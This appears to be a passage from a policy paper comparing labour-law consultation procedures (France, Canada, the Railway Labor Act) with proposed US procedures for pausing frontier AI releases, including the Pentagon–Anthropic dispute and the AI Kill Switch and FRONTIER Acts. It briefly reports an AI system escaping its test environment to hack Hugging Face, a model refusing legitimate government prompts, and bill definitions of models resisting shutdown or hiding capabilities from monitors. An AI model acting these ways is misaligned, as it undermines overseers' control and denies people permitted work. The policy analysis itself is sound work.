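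The company argued that it was still testing. The judge found that all the employees concerned were using the tools, at least in part, and treated this "pilot phase" as the first stage of deployment. In the labour-law weekly Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), the lawyer Maïté Ollivier argued that an employer may try out tools with some of its staff to choose one, but must consult before it starts introducing the chosen tool. A Paris judge had made a similar distinction in January 2024, in a case about a platform on which employees recorded how long each task took. The trial was temporary, but the company had already decided to introduce a new system, so it had to consult first.

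An employer had offered Microsoft's Copilot assistant to volunteers for four months and had not decided whether to keep it. In February 2026, a Paris judge held that the works council had no right to be consulted at that stage. The judge also found the alleged effects on health hypothetical and the effects on working conditions very limited. The council had argued that Copilot was an important change to working conditions. It might have done better by arguing that Copilot was a new technology, though CMS doubted this in *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important*.

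The same distinction would help with AI releases, because a developer can call almost anything a preview. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 was probably the start of a release under the French test, because the company had already promised general availability. Any required notice should therefore have come before the preview.

### What counts as a new technology

In July 2025 a court in Créteil ordered two subsidiaries of Infopro Digital, a trade magazine publisher, to consult their works councils about generative AI. It rejected the company's claim that the technology was not new. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal took an equally broad view of what counts as new and suspended AI tools at a specialist media company, including an editorial assistant that transcribed recordings, corrected text and suggested headlines. It held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, however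 common it is elsewhere, and even if employees had already used AI on their own initiative.

Upgrades are harder to classify. In September 2025 a Paris judge ruled on two tools at the broadcaster France Télévisions (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025*). One was MedIAGen, a secure platform that gave employees access to generative AI and let them build their own assistants. About 800 people had used it since spring 2024. The company wanted to offer it to everyone but had never consulted the central works council, and the judge suspended the rollout.

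The other was Raiponse, a chatbot that answered questions about pay, leave and other personnel matters. The company had consulted the council about the original version in 2022. In March 2025 the company replaced the underlying software with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The judge decided that the new version only added subjects and documents and let it continue.

That was sensible for a chatbot that answered questions about holiday entitlement, but the same rule would be dangerous for frontier models, because new versions can have abilities that earlier ones lacked.

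In January 2026, a Nanterre judge looked more closely at how the employer would use the software. CS Group, a French information technology company, wanted to replace a program that helped employees record their skills and write CVs with two new ones. The old program already used AI, and the judge accepted that the new ones did not do substantially more. But only two business units had used the old program, while the new ones would cover the whole workforce and feed into annual appraisals, training and the assignment of staff to projects. In the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026*, she suspended both new programs until the company had consulted its council.

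A release procedure could apply this reasoning. A model can pose a much greater risk when a developer gives it new tools or far more users, so a change in use should sometimes require a new notice even if its weights have not changed.

### What happened after a suspension

In most of these cases, there is little public information about what happened after the ruling. Infopro is the exception, though the account comes from the employees' representatives. The court had ordered the company to disable all the generative AI tools it provided until the consultation was over, with a penalty of €1,000 a day, according to *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, published by the journalists' union SNJ. Management disabled only two of them, ChatGPT and an assistant called Digi, and not until the end of August, six weeks after the ruling.

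The consultation began in late September. An expert firm spent two months on it and concluded that the company had presented an incomplete plan, had not trained its staff and did not know how AI would affect their jobs. Both councils gave unfavourable opinions. Management rejected their requests for an AI charter and for regular consultations as the rollout continued, but promised a training plan. Another union, the SNJ-CGT, reported in *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025) that management had switched both tools back on by 9 December.

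The pause of just over three months produced two expert reports and a training plan, but the deployment otherwise went ahead much as before. The representatives still valued the reports, which they could use in later negotiations. But a procedure that ends in an advisory opinion depends on the employer being willing to listen, and this employer had fought the consultation from the start. An AI board that could only publish recommendations would face the same difficulty with a determined developer.

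The penalties are modest. CS Group risked €500 a day for up to 90 days, a maximum of €45,000, for ignoring the suspension, and another €45,000 on the same terms for failing to open the consultation. France Télévisions risked €1,500 a day for up to six months, or roughly €270,000 if the court counted one breach a day. A council can go back to court if the employer still refuses to comply, but delaying the deployment might cost a large company more than the fine.

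Employers' lawyers reasonably complain about the evidence. The judge in the France Télévisions case acknowledged that nobody yet knew precisely how MedIAGen would affect jobs. In CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, the law professor Grégoire Loiseau objected that she had ordered a consultation on only a suspicion of risk, even though 800 people had been using the platform long enough for any effects to show. He thought the council should first have to identify a foreseeable risk, and that judges should weigh the harm a suspension would cause against what a late consultation could still achieve.

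His first demand is fair if the pause is long or the objector can veto the project. It is less persuasive for a month or two of consultation, because much of the purpose of consultation is to find out what the tool will do. The illustrative AI procedure requires more of the objector than French law does, since the agency must set out its evidence before the hold goes beyond the notice period. That seems right, because the hold could then last another 65 days.

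### Canada: notice, then bargaining

The Canada Labour Code applies to federally regulated industries, including banks, telecommunications, airlines and the main railways. Unionised employers in these industries must give the union at least 120 days' written notice of a technological change that is likely to affect the working conditions or job security of a significant number of employees. The Code defines a technological change as introducing a different kind of equipment or material, together with a directly related change in how the employer operates.

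The union then has 30 days to ask the Canada Industrial Relations Board, a federal tribunal, for permission to reopen the contract. The board can grant it if the change is likely to substantially harm the employment conditions or job security of a significant number of employees. If it does, the employer must hold the change back until the two sides agree or have been through the Code's bargaining and conciliation steps, which end with a 21-day cooling-off period. The Code, as published by Justice Canada, also bars the employer from altering pay or any other term of employment without the union's consent during this bargaining. If there is still no agreement, the employer can go ahead and the union can strike. If the employer gave no notice, the board can stop the change for up to 120 days and order the employer to reinstate and compensate employees who lost their jobs.

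Of the three systems, this one is closest to the Railway Labor Act because it combines notice, a freeze, government conciliation and a cooling-off period, and then allows self-help.

No ready count exists of how many notices employers have given or how often unions have won permission to bargain, so it is hard to say whether the procedure works. Several of its features probably limit its use. A union and an employer can agree to replace the statutory rules on technological change with their own. An employer could also argue that an AI subscription on existing computers is not a new kind of equipment, or that software that takes over a few more tasks with each update never affects a significant number of people at once.

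In *Employment and Social Development Canada's consultation*, a submission to a government review, the large Canadian union Unifor opposed extending conciliation unless both sides consent. It argued that employers would use the time to put off serious bargaining. In a dispute over new technology, however, the employer is usually the side in a hurry, so the same delay would help the union.

| | Germany | France | Canada |
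|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Software able to monitor employees | New technology, in a company with at least 50 employees | Technological change likely to affect a significant number of unionised employees |
| Length of the pause | Until agreement or an award; no fixed limit | Usually one or two months; longer if the case goes to court | At least 120 days' notice; longer if the union wins the right to bargain |
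| Who decides | Employer and council together, or a conciliation board | Employer, after hearing the council | Employer, after notice and any required bargaining |
| What happened to the deployment | ChatGPT stayed in use in Hamburg | Infopro's two tools returned after about three months | No ready figures |

### Beyond one employer

These systems work as well as they do partly because the parties are clear. Employees have elected their representatives, and the employer controls the software, so a judge who wants it switched off knows to order the employer to do it. By contrast, the people a frontier model might harm have not chosen anyone to negotiate for them.

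A workplace pause is also much less disruptive than a hold on a release. When Infopro disabled ChatGPT, its staff lost access through their employer, but everyone else could still use it, and the effect on OpenAI was probably negligible. A hold on a new model keeps it from every customer at once, so French companies' ability to tolerate a few months without a tool is little evidence that a developer could tolerate a similar delay.

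The European rules are a better model for disputes over deployment by an employer, and Congress would have to invent little. It could give staff representatives a month or two to examine a new AI system with an expert paid by the employer, and send disagreements over monitoring and the use of employees' data to a board with a neutral chair. It should require any order to list the tools and users it covers, because Infopro's management and employees disagreed about how much the company had to switch off, and the France Télévisions order did not specify whether the 800 existing users had to stop.

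Even that would protect people only as employees. A hospital's works council could delay a diagnostic system because of the data it records about nurses, but the council would have no comparable right to act for patients whom the system might misdiagnose.

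## Who would bargain and who would judge

The Railway Labor Act settles who represents whom before a dispute begins. An AI law would have to do the same for a much larger and more loosely defined group of people. It would also need neutral third parties whom both a developer and the government could trust.

### What makes a railway dispute negotiable

The employees in each craft, such as train engineers or aircraft mechanics, choose one representative by majority. If they dispute the choice, the NMB investigates, holds a secret ballot if necessary, and certifies the winner. The carrier must then deal with that union. The U.S. Congress also barred each side from interfering with the other's choice, and a carrier that does so deliberately risks a fine of up to $20,000, six months in prison, or both. The resulting contract covers everyone in the craft, including those who wanted a different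 union. A mediator therefore knows whom to invite, though members can still vote a deal down, as TCU's did on Long Island.

The two sides also need each other. A railway cannot quickly replace its engineers, and engineers who leave lose their seniority. A stoppage costs the railway revenue and the engineers wages. A contract also covers dozens of subjects, so a union can trade a work rule it cares little about for a raise it cares about a lot.

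An AI release affects many people who have no such relationship. Their place in mediation depends on whether they have a recognised right to take part, something to offer, and the authority to make commitments for the people they represent.

The developer clearly qualifies. It decides whether to release the model, and it can offer filters, later dates or a shorter list of customers.

The federal government has a duty to protect the public, and it can offer a developer a lot in a negotiation. It can share classified warnings, help likely victims prepare, or promise not to restrict a model. But its departments contradict one another, as they did in July over whether anyone had approved Fable. A developer that settles with one agency needs to know that another will not impose the same restriction a week later. The illustrative procedure prevents this during the hold, and Congress should extend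 the protection to any settlement.

A federal agency also cannot promise what a state will do. California has its own frontier AI law, which has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law.

Customers lose access during a hold, and some need the model to defend their own systems. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that companies left off an official list of trusted partners may be less prepared for new cyber threats. But customers want different things, and none can make commitments for the others. They would be more useful as witnesses than as negotiators, telling the board what they would lose and how long they need to repair their software.

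Rival developers can afford to test one another's models, so they may have the best evidence, but they also gain when a competitor has to wait. Amazon was both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor when its researchers found the Fable jailbreak. If rivals helped negotiate terms that all of them would follow, they would also raise the antitrust problem again.

The public has the most at stake and the least ability to bargain. An advocacy group could speak for some people, but if it accepted a compromise, another group could still sue. In a democracy, the agency is usually expected to represent everyone. This works reasonably well when the agency shares the public's concern, but badly when the agency itself wants to use the model and would rather not object.

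An AI law could partly fill this gap by letting governors request a board without joining the negotiations, as the commuter-railway procedure does. Governors might request one when the federal agency has ignored a serious danger.

| Affected group | Right to take part | What it can offer | Whom it can commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Clear | Filters, staged access, dates, test results | Itself |
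| Federal government | Clear once Congress names an agency | A promise not to restrict the model; warnings; help for defenders | The named agency; other departments only if the law says so; not the states |
| Customers | None as a group | Evidence of what they need and how exposed they are | Their own companies |
| Rival developers | Weak, because they gain from delay | Comparative tests; similar safeguards | Themselves, at some antitrust risk |
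| The public | Through elected officials | Political acceptance | Nobody |

Therefore, only the developer and one named agency should bargain. The others should be able to give evidence to the board and read its report.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The AI dispute of 2026 that most resembled a labour negotiation was about how the military could use a model, not whether a company could release one. It involved two identifiable parties with an existing relationship, who had held talks for months. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

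American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn, the two sides began discussing a new deployment on the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract terms by email.

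On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it did not, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage a national security system. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The second threat treated Anthropic as too important to do without, even though the first treated it as too dangerous to use.

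Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the formal letter later that day.

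Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also held that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before penalising it. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against some of the agencies. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

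The Washington appeals court reached the opposite result on the second statute. It refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on 25 September, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

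The Pentagon's case goes beyond a complaint about criticism. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael said Anthropic had suggested that officials who needed an exception could call the company for permission in real time, which a commander could reasonably object to.

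Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

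### What a mediator could have changed

A mediator would first have asked whether Michael had authority to settle. Lin found that the government was following two courses at once, with Michael trading drafts by email while Hegseth threatened a public penalty. The Railway Labor Act requires each side to use negotiators it has "designated and authorized". A mediator who enforced that requirement here would probably have discovered the problem well before the deadline.

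A status quo obligation would have removed the deadline. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's two restrictions for two years, so Justice Black's test from the Shore Line case would have kept those restrictions in place on existing systems during the talks. The new platform would have had to wait. The Pentagon could reply that a supplier should not be able to freeze military policy during active operations. That argument is stronger for a new and urgent need than for work the Pentagon was already doing with Claude.

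A neutral with technical staff could also have narrowed the factual dispute in February by checking whether Anthropic could disable or alter Claude once the military had deployed it. In the memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might do so in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a deployed model, and could not see what military users asked. The government did not rebut this evidence, and by August it had largely abandoned the argument.

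Anthropic could still have trained unwelcome behaviour into a future model before delivering it, and a model can refuse legitimate requests even if nobody intended it to. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude it was using refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix that. Testers could look for similar refusals in military versions, but they could never prove that none would occur.

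The parties had more room to compromise on autonomous weapons than on surveillance. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly about reliability, so the parties could have agreed on tests that Claude would have to pass before the company lifted the restriction for a particular use. Better tests would not address the complaint that surveillance law was out of date, but the parties might have agreed on a narrower definition of the surveillance that the contract prohibited.

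If they still could not agree, a mediator could have arranged an orderly separation. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. One of the statutes Hegseth used requires a finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives officials had considered. With an orderly separation, Anthropic would have lost a customer without any threat to its other business. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company in alarm after the government's announcements.

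But a mediator could not have changed the parties' principles or given the Pentagon a strong need to settle. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would have set a precedent. He also told the company that he had many other suppliers. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by 11 September the Pentagon was ready to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October. A railway facing a strike has a stronger need to settle because it cannot hire another workforce in seven months.

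Anthropic had some leverage too. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues that forced access to a model is a "depreciating asset". Officials might obtain the current version, but competitors would overtake it within months, and the researchers needed to build a better one could leave. This is a thought experiment, but it suggests why Hegseth's threat to compel the company was weaker than it sounded.

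A mediator also could not have made a settlement with the Pentagon bind the rest of the government. News reports in April said that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon was defending its ban in court. The Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reported that Michael posted in September that the Pentagon still considered the company a supply chain risk, a day after Lutnick had made public remarks about Anthropic. One of the restrictions was meant to protect Americans from surveillance, but those Americans had no part in the talks.

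### Keeping the neutrals neutral

The NMB's members serve staggered three-year terms. Nobody may join the board while working for a carrier or union, or while having a financial or other interest in one. The ban covers every carrier and union in the industry, not only those in a particular dispute. The members choose their own chairman each year and stay on after their terms end until their successors take office.

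The president may dismiss a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance or ineligibility, but this rule may offer little protection. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 without alleging any such fault, although its members had a nearly identical safeguard. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, his lawyers asked the Supreme Court to overrule the 1935 precedent that allowed Congress to limit dismissals in this way. In September 2025, the justices let the dismissal take effect while they considered the case.

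Congress would be unwise to make an AI mediation office's neutrality depend on a clause of this kind. A mediator whom the president can fire for displeasing him or her cannot credibly mediate between a developer and one of the president's departments. Even a firm limit on dismissals would leave the president free to nominate loyal members or to leave seats empty as members resign. Enough vacancies would leave the NMB without the two members it needs for a quorum.

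Emergency boards have fewer formal protections, since the president picks their members for each dispute and sets their pay. Trump appointed both boards in the Long Island dispute, and both sided mainly with the unions. This is mildly reassuring, but he had no obvious stake in that contract and the railway belonged to a state with a Democratic governor, whereas one of the parties to an AI dispute would work for him.

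The list of cleared experts in the illustrative procedure would be a better safeguard if the parties could narrow it. If the list held fifteen names, each side could strike four, and the mediation office could draw three by lot from the seven or more left. Neither side would then face a panel it had good reason to distrust.

Finding fifteen disinterested experts could be difficult. Ziosi names eighteen people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, and two of them have since joined frontier developers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic and Dean Ball at OpenAI. Many university researchers receive grants or computing power from AI companies, and ordinary pension funds hold shares in the largest ones.

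A ban on every interest would leave almost nobody eligible. The National Mediation Board accepts mediators who used to work for unions or carriers, and an AI law could allow past employment after a gap of two or three years. It should prohibit current pay, grants and individual shareholdings, and it should stop members from taking a job with any developer soon after they have judged a case. That last rule would discourage some good candidates, since developers pay far more than the government does.

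### Candidates for an AI board

Senator Warner's second bill would put a safety board inside the Commerce Department. The board could have expert staff and clear authority, but it would belong to the department that imposed the June export controls. Sexton asked whether officials would have issued the same order if someone had phoned them about a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had abilities similar to Fable's. A board whose members report to the commerce secretary could not answer that question convincingly, even if its analysis were excellent.

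CAISI has the same problem and a heavier workload. Neil Chilson counted six model releases in three months. At that pace, CAISI would have to examine 24 models a year. Even if it spent its entire present budget of $15 million on these examinations, it would have only $625,000 for each. With the $100 million that Sexton proposes, it would have about $4.2 million for each.

Private evaluators can hire at market salaries, but the developers they examine would pay them, and a harsh evaluator might lose clients. A law could fix this by charging all developers a fee and letting the mediation office assign the work. Even then, an evaluator that had approved a company's safeguards a few months earlier should not judge an objection to them, because it would be defending its own work.

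Courts are the most independent option, and may be what Senator Cruz had in mind when he asked for "independent judges". Federal judges serve for life, and a president cannot dismiss them. But the two courts in the Anthropic litigation reached different answers. They applied different statutes and deferred to the Pentagon to different degrees. In April the Washington court declined to intervene, contrasting the financial harm to one company with judges managing military technology during a war.

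Judges also have limited ways to settle technical questions. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The judges had to work from the parties' written evidence, whereas a panel with access to the model could have tested how often it refused military requests.

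The litigation moved quickly for a court case but slowly compared with AI progress. Lin issued her temporary order 17 days after Anthropic sued, which shows that a court can restore the status quo in an emergency. Her final ruling took 171 days and the Washington decision took 200, even though the appeals court had expedited the case. At METR's estimated rate of progress, the length of tasks frontier models can complete would more than triple in 200 days.

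| Candidate | Independence | Technical skill | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board inside the Commerce Department | Weak, because the department would often be a party | Potentially good | Potentially fast |
| CAISI | Weak, for the same reason | Strong, with easier access to classified information | Fast for one model; queues likely on its present budget |
| Private evaluators | Better protected from the White House, but paid by developers | Varies; clearances are an obstacle | Fast if already cleared |
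| Federal judges | Strongest | Weak without outside experts | Weeks for a temporary order; about six months for a ruling |
| Three experts from a list that both sides can trim | Good, if the rules on interests are strict | Good, if enough experts are willing | 30 days, if already cleared |

The panel of three is the best choice to judge a release dispute, but it should not work alone. CAISI could run the tests the panel asks for, with the developer's engineers watching, and the panel could hire a private evaluator to repeat any test whose result either side disputes. Courts would decide whether everyone had followed the law.

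Such a panel would have far fewer cases than CAISI, because it would review a model only after an agency had objected and mediation had failed. There were three release disputes between April and July 2026, a rate of about nine a year. If every dispute reached a board and took 30 days, an average of 9 × 30 / 365, or about 0.7, panels would sit at once. A formal right to object might triple the number of disputes, which would still require only two or three panels at a time.

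The clearances would take much longer than the hearings. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before it let the company support top-secret work. Vetting individual experts may be quicker, but an office that started looking for them after an agency objected would probably miss its 30-day deadline.

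## What happens when the waiting period ends

A panel's report is only advice, so how seriously each side takes it depends on what can happen after the last waiting period ends. The Long Island Rail Road unions were free to strike in 2026, and they did. In the 2022 national freight rail dispute, Congress intervened before the unions could strike. The same Act governed both disputes, but the parties faced different outcomes if they failed to agree.

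### The freight dispute of 2022

The freight railways and twelve unions, representing about 115,000 workers, began direct talks in November 2019. By February 2022 the unions had applied for mediation. The NMB released the parties from mediation in June, starting the first 30-day cooling-off period. (The Congressional Research Service's *The Railway Labor Act and Congressional Action* (2023) dates the end of mediation to July, when that period was running out.) On 15 July President Biden created Emergency Board 250.

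The board reported on 16 August. It recommended raises totalling 24 per cent for the years 2020 to 2024, $5,000 in bonuses and one more personal day a year. It also recommended that the unions withdraw their demand for paid sick leave.

William Gould, a former chairman of the National Labor Relations Board, wrote in Bloomberg Law that autumn that sick leave was the sticking point. Workers resented points-based attendance policies like BNSF's, and the unions wanted 15 paid sick days a year, which the railways said would cost $680 million a year. Gould complained that the emergency board had rejected the demand on written submissions and left workers to contest refusals of leave through a long grievance process.

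Talks with the Biden administration produced a tentative deal on 15 September, shortly before the final 30 days ended. It kept the 24 per cent raise and promised an immediate payment averaging $11,000, but no paid sick leave. The parties agreed to keep waiting while union members voted. Eight unions ratified the deal. The track workers, the signal workers, the boilermakers and SMART-TD's train crews rejected it, though SMART-TD's yardmasters voted in favour. A strike could begin after 9 December.

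Congress acted a week before that. On 2 December Biden signed a joint resolution that imposed the tentative agreements on everyone who had not ratified them, including the workers who had just voted no. The House had also passed a measure to address sick leave, but it failed in the Senate, where it got 52 votes to 43 and needed 60.

A national strike would have stopped about 30 per cent of the country's freight, and Gould wrote that trucking companies would have needed 460,000 more vehicles to carry it. Few legislators would have allowed such a strike, and both the railways and the unions could predict that.

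### How often Congress steps in

Congress has used four methods to postpone or end disputes that outlasted the RLA's procedures:

- It has extended the wait, as it did by 60 days for the Maine Central Railroad in August 1986.
- It has sent the parties to another board, in 1970 and 1991.
- It has imposed a board's recommendations, in 1982, 1986 and 1988.
- It has ordered binding arbitration, in 1963 over the firemen and in 1992 for Amtrak and Conrail.

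A second extension in 1988 and the 2022 law bring the count to ten statutes. The total is higher, because Welborn and the Congressional Research Service list only examples. Welborn found that courts had generally upheld such laws.

Neither of the two extensions produced a settlement. Congress imposed terms on the Maine Central 40 days after extending its waiting period, and on the Chicago and North Western 36 days after extending that one. In both disputes the extra time only delayed the decision, though both were unusually hard to settle.

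### How the prospect of a law affects bargaining

Critics of intervention argue that once an emergency board has reported and both sides expect Congress to impose the board's terms, the side that likes the report has no reason to offer anything better. The other side has little reason to settle either, since it may get more from legislators than from its opponent. In the critics' view, the two sides end up lobbying the board and then Congress instead of bargaining with each other.

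The freight dispute fits this account. Suppose, for illustration, that a strike would have cost the railways $2 billion. If they had been sure that Congress would not intervene, granting sick leave at $680 million a year might have seemed worthwhile. If they thought there was a 75 per cent chance that Congress would forbid the strike, its expected cost fell to $500 million, less than one year of sick leave. Whatever the actual figure, a likely intervention lowers the expected cost of refusing. Union members could also vote no at less risk, because a long strike was unlikely and the Senate came within eight votes of supporting them on sick leave.

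The prospect of a law does not always prevent voluntary agreement. In 2022, eight of the twelve rail unions ratified the deal without being forced to. Neither side can rely on Congress for a good outcome, since it might extend the wait, order arbitration or impose terms that neither side wants. Memories of 2022 may also have helped the next national round end in voluntary agreements. The prospect of a law seems to do most damage after a board has reported, when each side can guess what the law will contain. Before then, uncertainty about the law may even help the two sides agree.

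Congress cannot credibly promise to stay out of a national railway strike, so Gould proposed changing what it imposes to binding final-offer selection, similar to the arbitration of 1992. The arbitrator would first show both sides a draft award in private, so that they could negotiate again before it became final. Gould also wanted to speed up every earlier stage so that bargaining would finish at about the time the old contract expired.

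Binding final-offer selection would restore some risk for both sides, because neither could count on the board's terms. The draft award weakens that effect, since one side learns from it that they are winning. But the draft would still let the parties correct an award based on a misunderstanding of the workplace, which was Gould's main complaint about Board 250.

Final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's offer, is riskier for AI than for wage disputes, where the worst result is an expensive contract. An arbitrator might find a developer's proposed safeguards inadequate and an agency's needlessly severe. A version for AI disputes would need to let the arbitrator reject both offers when each would leave a serious danger in place.

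### Four ways to end an AI hold

In the illustrative AI procedure, the developer may release the model when the last pause expires. The RLA process ordinarily ends the same way, but with the possibility that Congress will intervene, which the AI procedure lacks. A regulator could instead have the power to keep blocking the model, as the licensing proposals would allow. Another option is a temporary order that lapses unless a court renews it. Similarly, a federal restraining order issued without hearing the other side lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Finally, the legislature could decide each case itself.

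The access bills of 2026, such as Senator Warner's S.5061, let officials examine a model but give them no veto. By December, the leading proposals went further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary stop an unacceptably dangerous release. The third was a revised FRONTIER Act. The original FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced on 23 July, detail how such orders might begin and end.

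### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop the system running and shut it down.

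The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, could order a company to use those controls only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include cases in which a system interferes with an instruction to shut down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitor, or escapes its operators' control. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage also counts.

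The order would have no expiry date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day.

These powers would not have applied to the Fable jailbreak in June, because nobody reported that the model had escaped control or caused harm on that scale. The bill covers accidents and rogue behaviour, so a government worried about what hackers might soon do would need other powers.

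The bill might even miss some rogue behaviour. In July an OpenAI system broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill excludes anything that occurs within "red-teaming or other structured testing". A company could argue that the exclusion covers a test that got out of hand, though an attack on another company's real computers fits it poorly. Congress should close that gap. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was trying to add model-containment language to that act because of the same incident.

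### The FRONTIER Act

The July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives would let the commerce secretary restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, before any harm occurred. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

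An order would at first be provisional, based on a preliminary judgment. The secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would have to state the conditions for ending it and describe any fix that would remove the danger.

The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the secretary could not issue another on the same facts. To continue the restriction, the secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times, for 90 days each, by making new findings each time.

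The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing inside the Commerce Department, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary would bear the burden of proof but could also choose the hearing officer, a weakness that any board inside Commerce would share. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on certain constitutional claims. A federal district court in Washington could then set aside the final order if it was unlawful or arbitrary.

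If the secretary had issued such an order against Fable on 12 June, it would have lapsed by 27 July. A final order issued on 27 July would have run until 25 October and could have been renewed repeatedly after that. Anthropic would have received written reasons and conditions for release, which Lutnick's letter did not include. But it might have had to wait more than six weeks for ordinary review by a judge, longer than the models were actually offline.

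The two sides would also have argued over whether the bill applied. Anthropic found that other public models could reproduce the working exploit in Amazon's report, so it could have said that the help was already publicly available. The government could have pointed to another clause, which excludes publicly available information only if people can get it from something other than an AI model of this kind. The drafters should say plainly whether help that a rival model can give counts as publicly available.

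The bill has another gap. It would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials might avoid that limit by giving a different reason. Lutnick's letter cited access by foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could say that an export restriction on those grounds was not about an imminent catastrophe.

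| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Who may issue an order | Homeland security secretary, through CISA | Commerce secretary |
| What must have happened | A covered incident | An imminent catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred |
| How long an order lasts | No expiry date | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable without limit |
| Review within the department | Request within 48 hours; decision within five days | Request within ten days; hearing and decision within 30 |
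| Court review | Petition to the Washington appeals court within 60 days | District court in Washington, after a final order; some constitutional claims sooner |
| Publicity | Report to Congress | Congress receives every order; public sees final orders, with redactions |
| Highest civil penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

### Disclosure, courts and a congressional override

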